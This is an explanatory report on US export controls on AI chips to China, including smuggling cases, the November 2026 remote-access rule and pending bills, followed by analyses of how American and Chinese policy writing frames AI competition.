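Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits. Its TPP of 2,368 was about a seventh of the H100's, but its memory was faster. That made it weak for training but good for running finished models, where memory speed is often the bottleneck. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

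In July the administration reversed itself and allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the permission was part of an agreement in which China would resume sales of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips in China. Officials had until then decided on licences on security grounds, and many critics objected to selling them. They argued that if the H20 was dangerous, a payment did not make it safer. The administration replied that Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia's chips and software would stay dependent on them, while a ban would give the market to Huawei.

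The Chinese government also had doubts about this dependence. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let someone track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. For a few months afterward, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip while the American government permitted its export, and sales were small.

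Export controls became a more open part of trade bargaining in autumn 2025. In September BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies on it. China answered in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, each government suspended its new measure for a year. They later extended the wider truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

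On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent. This was a much larger concession than the H20, because the H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP and was Nvidia's best chip until the B200 generation began shipping in late 2024. BIS formally changed the policy on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then officials had applied a "presumption of denial", refusing a licence unless the applicant had an exceptional case. They would now judge each application for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips on its merits. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not the B200.

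The conditions were strict on paper. A seller had to certify that exports would not leave American customers short (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026), and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. The Chinese importer had to screen its own customers and prevent prohibited users from using the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Officials in Washington would find it hard to check whether the importer kept these promises, and a military laboratory that wanted the chips would presumably use a civilian name.

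An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test every shipment, which helps the government collect its 25 percent. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration charges an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing, before they go on to China. Chinese customs officials stopped H200 shipments at first, and Beijing has continued to restrain purchases, so China receives fewer chips than the licences allow.

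### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented computing

The simplest way to evade the controls is to lie about where chips are going. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the preceding year. Its members used false buyers and covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The *Financial Times* had reported in July that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20.

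Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain, since nobody can count successful smuggling directly. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Across that range, smuggling could be anything from a nuisance to one of China's main sources of computing power.

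A buyer can also conceal its identity by ordering through another company. In 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a component made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC traced the component to an order from Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipments. BIS now requires chip factories to assume that an advanced design is subject to controls unless they can show otherwise.

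Some sellers thought they could legally sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies without a licence. The 2023 rules required a licence for these sales anywhere in the world. But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the same regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing it, sellers could claim to be unsure which requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance that the licence requirement had been in force all along, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. By then Chinese companies had reportedly bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026). The article suggests the loophole could also explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. It may explain part of the rise, but American companies were also building data centres there.

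Finally, a Chinese company can rent chips located abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia owns the chips and engineers in Beijing log in to use them, no chip enters China, and for years no general American rule prohibited this. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, trained models on rented Nvidia servers, and flew home with the results. Renting gives a developer most of what it would get from owning the chips. Some analysts preferred renting to sales because the chips stay outside China and an American order could in principle cut off the customer. Others replied that what matters is the trained model, which no one can take back.

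### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became the best-known case because it ran a rental business while investigators suspected it of smuggling. It provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. American officials suspect it also diverted advanced Nvidia chips into China, which would be illegal, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

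The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Singapore followed in February 2025. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore's government suspected that Huang had given inaccurate information about her role but concluded that it lacked evidence of a crime. She left Megaspeed in August 2025, according to the Associated Press article *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). The company says its business is lawful, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

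In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted. Singapore's police were also investigating the company.

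### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Days later BIS issued a rule on rented computing, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, roughly 760 H200s. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit is low enough to cover any serious training project in one place.

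Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's provisions against evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that bought chips for permitted customers needs a licence before it turns them over to Chinese customers. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after the administration promised to do so.

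The exceptions are wide. Companies headquartered in the United States can send chips to their own data centres in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. Computing for recommendation systems, which choose what to show users of shopping and social media sites, is also exempt, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The same chips can also train language models, so this exemption depends on someone checking what customers run.

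A Chinese developer could also rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites and stay below the limit everywhere. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running finished models. Enforcement also depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the rule's implication that some earlier rental arrangements were already illegal. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may change the text afterwards.

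### Bills before Congress

Congress has been less willing than the president to bargain over chip controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill, from the New York Republican Michael Lawler, would extend export control law to the use of chips over a network. The November rule works indirectly, through licences to supply the chips, so the bill would still give BIS firmer legal ground to regulate chip rental itself.

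Senators have proposed to let Congress review licences for AI chips going to China. Other bills would have the Commerce Department track where chips end up, or press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Software could track a chip by estimating its location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. Nvidia has opposed building such controls into its products, and the idea would also reinforce the suspicions that Beijing raised about the H20. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by the time a new Congress meets in January 2027.

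### What the governments have agreed about AI

The two governments have also held talks about AI itself, but these have produced much less detail than the chip controls. Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification. Neither government gave up much by making it, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine make that decision.

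The talks lapsed when Biden left office. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to a new round on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The agreement was probably not a priority for Washington, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI or chips. The leaders also created a Board of Trade but limited it to "non-sensitive goods", which kept advanced chips off its agenda.

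The Washington summit of September 2026 produced the AI dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and its next session was due in November. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight. A week later, neither government had publicly defined an incident or said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. A company might also hesitate to report a failure that revealed what its newest model could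 do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote access rule took effect. Accounts of the meeting differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and presented the need to keep AI under human control as a remark by Xi. Bessent said the two countries had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on "minimum guardrails" without saying what they were. None of the three accounts mentions a limit on how either country develops AI or a change to the chip controls.

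## How U.S. policy writing came to describe AI as a race with China

American officials were treating AI as a source of military advantage by 2014, but they seldom called it a race, and China was only one of the rivals they had in mind. In 2024 an official commission asked Congress to fund a programme to race to AGI, and in July 2025 the White House put the word "race" in the title of its AI plan. During this period officials used the rivalry to justify very different policies, including limiting chip sales to China and later loosening those limits.

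### The Third Offset and the 2017 strategy

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel wrote to the Pentagon's leaders that American dominance in key kinds of warfare was "eroding". He put his deputy, Robert Work, in charge of the response, which they called the Third Offset. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technical advantage that makes up for an enemy's larger numbers. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet army in the 1950s, and on guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 Russia and China had guided weapons of their own. Work chose AI and autonomous machines as the next advantage, and the Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the effort over five years.

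Work wanted to deter Russia and China from war by convincing them that they would lose. Unlike a race, deterrence has no end point, and he expected rivals to copy new systems quickly because much of the technology came from commercial companies. In April 2017 he set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors".

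China became more prominent in U.S. policy writing about AI after July 2017, when the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That November, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and "dominate" the industry by 2030.

In its National Security Strategy of December 2017, the first Trump administration wrote that "great power competition returned" and named China and Russia as the main challengers. The strategy lists AI alongside other technologies such as gene editing and nanotechnology. The administration used it to support closer screening of foreign investment and possible visa limits for foreign science students, and Congress expanded the screening in 2018. These measures rest on strategic competition in general and would make sense even if AI had no special importance. Comparisons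 with the Soviet Union returned in the same period. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy writing that makes this comparison and sets out many ways to challenge it.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to advise it on what AI meant for defence. Schmidt chaired the commission and Work was vice-chair. Its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which sold computing services to the government or wanted to.

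In their final report, from March 2021, the commissioners wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They wanted more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. They also proposed that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

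Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, criticizes the commissioners for an obsession with speed. It quotes their complaint that "the U.S. government still operates at human speed, not machine speed", and objects that people moving as fast as they can have no time to ask whether the race itself is dangerous. The criticism fits the report's tone, but the commissioners also wrote chapters on testing AI systems and protecting civil liberties. They urged Washington to seek a commitment from Beijing and Moscow that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a similar principle in 2024. The commissioners also wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", because AI is not a single breakthrough, but four years later the White House likened the AI race to the space race.

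### Sullivan's speech

Jake Sullivan spoke on 16 September 2022 at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. He called for the largest possible lead in chips, replacing the commission's goal of staying two generations ahead, because he considered computing a "force multiplier" for the rest of the economy and the armed forces. He added that the export controls imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had shown that such measures could wear down an adversary over time as well as keep technology from it. The speech prepared the way for the October 2022 rules.

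The change of target was important because a government that wants to stay two generations ahead can stop adding restrictions once it has that margin, while one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to respond to every Chinese advance. Sullivan did not name a finish line, but his target already treated any progress by one country as a loss for the other.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some officials began to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the race's finish line. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas spread among policy advisers: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three were true, a lead of a few months could decide the race, so chip controls would serve a purpose even if China could eventually get around them. Transformer,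 citing *WIRED*, traces much of the work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied risks of human extinction at Oxford.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000, reports each year on how trade with China affects American security. In November 2024 its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, Congress would let agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project its highest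 priority rating, so that suppliers had to fill the project's orders first.

The proposal comes closer to the race model than any earlier official document, since it involves a single prize and a government trying to reach it first. But the commissioners gave little evidence that Beijing had an AGI programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who publicly argued for the proposal, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. He later joined the State Department.

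The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also awkward because the Americans who built the atomic bomb believed they were racing Germany, whose programme had stalled by 1942. They did not learn this until late 1944, and they continued working on the bomb afterwards.

Congress did not create the programme, but in November 2025 Donald Trump ordered a "Genesis Mission", which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Department of Energy to combine government data and supercomputers for AI-assisted science, a more modest goal than AGI.

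### "Winning the Race"

The July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, lists more than 90 actions. Its prize differs from the one the 2024 commissioners had in mind: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". By this measure, a country wins when other countries build on its chips, models and software. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer.

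A race for customers calls for different policies from a race to AGI. If AGI is close, every advanced chip sold to China helps it get there first, but if the aim is to have everyone use American technology, selling chips abroad advances that aim. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift from guarding the American lead in AI chips to using that lead to export chips, data storage and models together. The shift was incomplete, since the plan also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls and for tests of advanced models for national security risks. Biden's officials and Trump's both said they were trying to beat China, but they disagreed about whether to sell it chips.

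At home, the administration used the race to argue for faster approval of data centres, more government purchases of AI and the removal of regulations. Under the plan, agencies are also to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal AI money.

### Who promoted the idea

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces who promoted the race narrative from 2017 to 2025. It examines what companies, investors and officials said about China in places such as newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings, and compares those statements with the policies the speakers wanted. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws on this research, adds contracts, donations and interviews with China specialists. The article starts with companies that faced regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's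 handling of user data, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

Military suppliers used the race argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's yearly budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. In January 2025 Wang told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

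Many of the people who shaped Biden's policy worked at research organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, and they mostly wanted chip controls. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) Under Trump, investors and former executives from companies such as Scale AI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had more influence, and many of them wanted less regulation.

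In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

This evidence shows that many promoters of the race stood to gain from it. It explains policy less well, because it doesn't show what officials would have done without the lobbying. The Pentagon had turned to AI for military advantage three years before the companies' campaign began, although Work had Russia in mind as much as China.

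### An interested speaker can still be right

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, writing that the idea of China being locked in a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* likewise calls the race for global dominance a fiction, at least initially, and says that many of its promoters stand to gain investment or looser rules.

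His claim is about a race to superintelligence and permanent dominance. Chinese officials talk openly about competing in AI, and Tech Policy Press' *Discourse about the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* observes that the Chinese Communist Party was keen to use the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to advertise the country's technological strength. So "almost entirely" may be right about the race to superintelligence but wrong about the weaker claim that the two countries compete hard over AI.

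A speaker who stands to gain from a warning can still be right, just as a company that sells smoke alarms can be right about the danger of fire. But the speaker's interest affects how strong the warning is as evidence. If a contractor would warn of Chinese progress whether or not it was happening, the warning is almost no evidence about China, and a listener has to look at Chinese budgets, chips and policies instead. Setting aside interested testimony leaves open whether there is a race.

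Interests also predict which policies people support better than they predict whether people believe in the race. Nvidia and Anthropic both talk about winning, but each recommends the policy that suits its business. Nvidia, which loses sales to export controls, calls them "misguided" and argues that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls to keep China from building powerful AI first.

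### The people who mean it

For many people in government the belief seems to have been sincere. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior staff "came back to China", and that those officials were blunter in private than in public. People who use an argument only for show would usually drop it in private. (A background talk with a journalist is not entirely private, of course, and officials leaving office had a record to defend.)

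Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has stated the sincere view more fully than most. He fears that China could overtake democracies economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of democracies expand their AI quickly, restrict rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case that year and then started an investment fund that would profit if he was right. Someone who believed the argument would probably invest the same way, though a critic may see the fund as a motive for making it.

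R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* describes a race with China that does not depend on AGI. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that American policy has been helping China, because poorly explained export controls and trade disputes have pushed other countries to replace American technology with local products, and China is ready to fill the gap with the networks and data centres it already builds abroad.

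Amodei believes in the rivalry, but in September 2026 he called for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Slowing down would hurt their companies somewhat, so it is hard to dismiss everything they say about China as a sales pitch. But rules that apply to every developer might also protect the leading companies from smaller ones, so their position may still be partly self-interested.

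### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, mostly sets aside whether there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help a country in one. He argues that it would help only if the speed gained produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers significantly, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost safeguards take away. He argues that none of these conditions holds. Whether rules slow developers significantly depends heavily on the rule, and much of the research he cites on this point concerns environmental regulation, so it may not apply well to tests of AI models.

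California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful AI models, became an early test of the argument about China in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He said the bill covered models based on their size and cost, with too little regard for how people used them, so the veto is not clear evidence that the argument about China worked. A year later he signed a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

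In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. American Edge, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements that year about protecting America's "competitive edge", and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Under such a patchwork, companies may have to meet dozens of different requirements, but a single federal standard would solve that problem as well as a ban would. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump pursued the same aim by executive order. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

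OpenAI applied the argument more widely in its March 2025 advice on the Action Plan, which mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on the data companies use to train AI. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out that this kind of argument brings companies government support as well as freedom from rules. The copyright case is at least coherent, since a developer with more data can train a better model. But citing the rivalry for every proposal gives policymakers little help in choosing among them.

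Sacks made a related argument about fairness when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, saying that Biden's executive order on AI had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same". However, China was already regulating its developers. Since August 2023, it had required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security review before release. Those rules mostly concern political content, so they do not show that China would match an American safety law.

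### Trump and Congress in autumn 2026

Trump used the race argument in September 2026, when leading AI developers proposed a slowdown. On 13 September, a day after Amodei called for restraint, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

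He did not always describe China as an opponent. Before Xi's visit later that month, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

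In November Trump briefly sounded more open to safety rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) noted that his government had just restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. Opposing regulation and restricting chip access are consistent if the goal is to stay ahead, because the first frees American developers and the second slows Chinese ones.

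Members of Congress have since proposed several bills to regulate the most advanced models. Party leaders had set out the main arguments in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge over China would be a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to slow development to protect the public. Altman responded to the worry about China by saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and he asked the government to help by coordinating with other countries. Altman's proposal could meet Johnson's objection only if China slowed down too. The members of Congress most worried about China have used the rivalry to argue for a different kind of regulation, stricter export controls, and an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia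 has strengthened their push.

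## How Chinese policy writing describes the competition

Chinese leaders have described AI as a field of international competition since 2017, but they seldom call it a race. Their policy texts usually say *jingzheng* (竞争), "competition", rather than *jingsai* (竞赛), "race", and the aim they repeat most often is to win "the initiative" (主动, *zhudong*). A country with the initiative chooses its own moves instead of responding to another country's. It could keep the initiative for decades without reaching a finish line, so the phrase fits strategic competition better than the race model. Other phrases in the same texts sound more like descriptions of a race, and Chinese military writers use the most race-like language.

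### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its AI plan on 20 July 2017. At the start of the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), it gave one purpose as building "China's first-mover advantage". It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a matter of national strength and security. (Barack Obama's administration had published two reports on AI nine months earlier.) The plan has three stages:

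| Year | Aim | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Reach "world-leading levels" and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

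Foreign readers usually quote the plan's 2030 aim, which is less clear in Chinese than in English. Chinese has no articles, so the phrase translated as "the world's primary AI innovation center" could also mean "a major AI innovation center of the world", which leaves room for others. Several countries can also be at a "world-leading level" at once. American officials mostly took the plan as a bid for first place, and its line about first-mover advantage gives that reading some support.

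Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the revenue of China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and already above the target for 2030. But officials have a lot of freedom in deciding which companies count as "core", and revenue is a poor measure of how good the models are.

In 2017 the State Council said that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Many of the uses it proposed for AI were domestic, such as health care, city management and care for an ageing population. It also wanted AI to help maintain "social stability" by detecting shifts in public mood early. That aim gives the government a reason to develop AI regardless of what the United States does.

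### Xi at the Politburo

The Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Communist Party, holds a study session about every six weeks. An expert lectures, Xi Jinping speaks, and state media publish a summary. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) cites the scholar Yiyi Lu to explain that the sessions also help the leaders agree among themselves and send signals to lower officials. Two of the sessions have dealt with AI.

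At the Politburo's first study session on AI, on 31 October 2018, Xi called AI an "important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology. He compared it to the lead goose in a flock, because progress in AI would pull other industries along. He also wanted China's core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Six months earlier, the American ban on supplying ZTE had shown the risk of relying on foreign technology, although Chinese leaders had wanted technological independence long before that.

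By the second session, on 25 April 2025, the United States had restricted chip sales for more than two years, and DeepSeek's models had surprised American developers. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that to "win superiority" in AI, China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He told officials to "face disparities head-on" and concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. *China Daily* ran Cao's *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (2025) on its front page under the words "first-mover advantage" and "competitive edge".

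Xi also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and he called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that China's leaders had not called these risks "unprecedented" before. They added that Xi had not specified which risks he meant.

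### Chokepoints and the whole-of-nation system

The Chinese phrase for a chokepoint is *kabozi* (卡脖子), literally "gripping the neck", meaning that a foreign supplier can cripple a whole industry by withholding one part. The phrase became common after the ZTE ban. In April 2018 the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* began a series on 35 technologies that China could not supply itself, from the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips to steel for aircraft. That May, Xi told China's leading scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them. In September 2020 Bai Chunli, then head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that the academy would turn the American list of restricted technologies into a list of research tasks.

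Xi's remedy is the "new whole-of-nation system" (新型举国体制, *xinxing juguo tizhi*). Under the old system, the state concentrated people and money on a single goal, such as building the atomic bomb in the 1960s or, later, winning Olympic medals. The new version relies more on companies. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who contributed to DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session, says it combines strong government support with an acceptance that markets are better at producing breakthroughs. The aim is "independent and controllable" (自主可控, *zizhu kekong*) technology, which no foreign government can cut off or tamper with.

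This is mostly the language of a country that feels vulnerable. Unlike a government in a race, one that only wanted secure supplies could relax once it had them. For now, both would do the same things, because China needs its own advanced chips either way. Xi's interest in chokepoints is not purely defensive. In a speech from April 2020, which a party journal published that autumn, he said China should make other countries more dependent on its supply chains so that it could retaliate if they cut it off.

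### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy and public services. The *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets diffusion targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), with a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It is unclear how officials will measure this. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts, China could meet the targets without much change in how people work.

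The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economic research organisation, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan (DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026)). The planners write that rivalry among major countries is "more intricate and intense than ever" and that China must "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition" (EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). They promise "unconventional measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and other weak points.

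Chorzempa thinks the plan is strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and use. He also points to military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". These metaphors are weaker evidence than they look in English, because Chinese officials also use military language for domestic campaigns, such as Xi's "battle" to end extreme poverty.

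The races in the plan are between Chinese research teams. Under what EUCLERA translates as "race-track" selection, several teams work on the same problem and the state backs those that do best.

AI is one of eight frontier fields in the plan, which also include nuclear fusion, quantum technology and space exploration. The planners mention "exploring pathways towards general AI" in half a sentence and set no date for it. They give far more space to applications, some of which address domestic problems. They admit that demand is sluggish and that demographic changes will strain the economy, and they want robots to fill jobs that employers cannot. Arcesati argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing treats AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and warns that Beijing's full commitment to it does not guarantee success.

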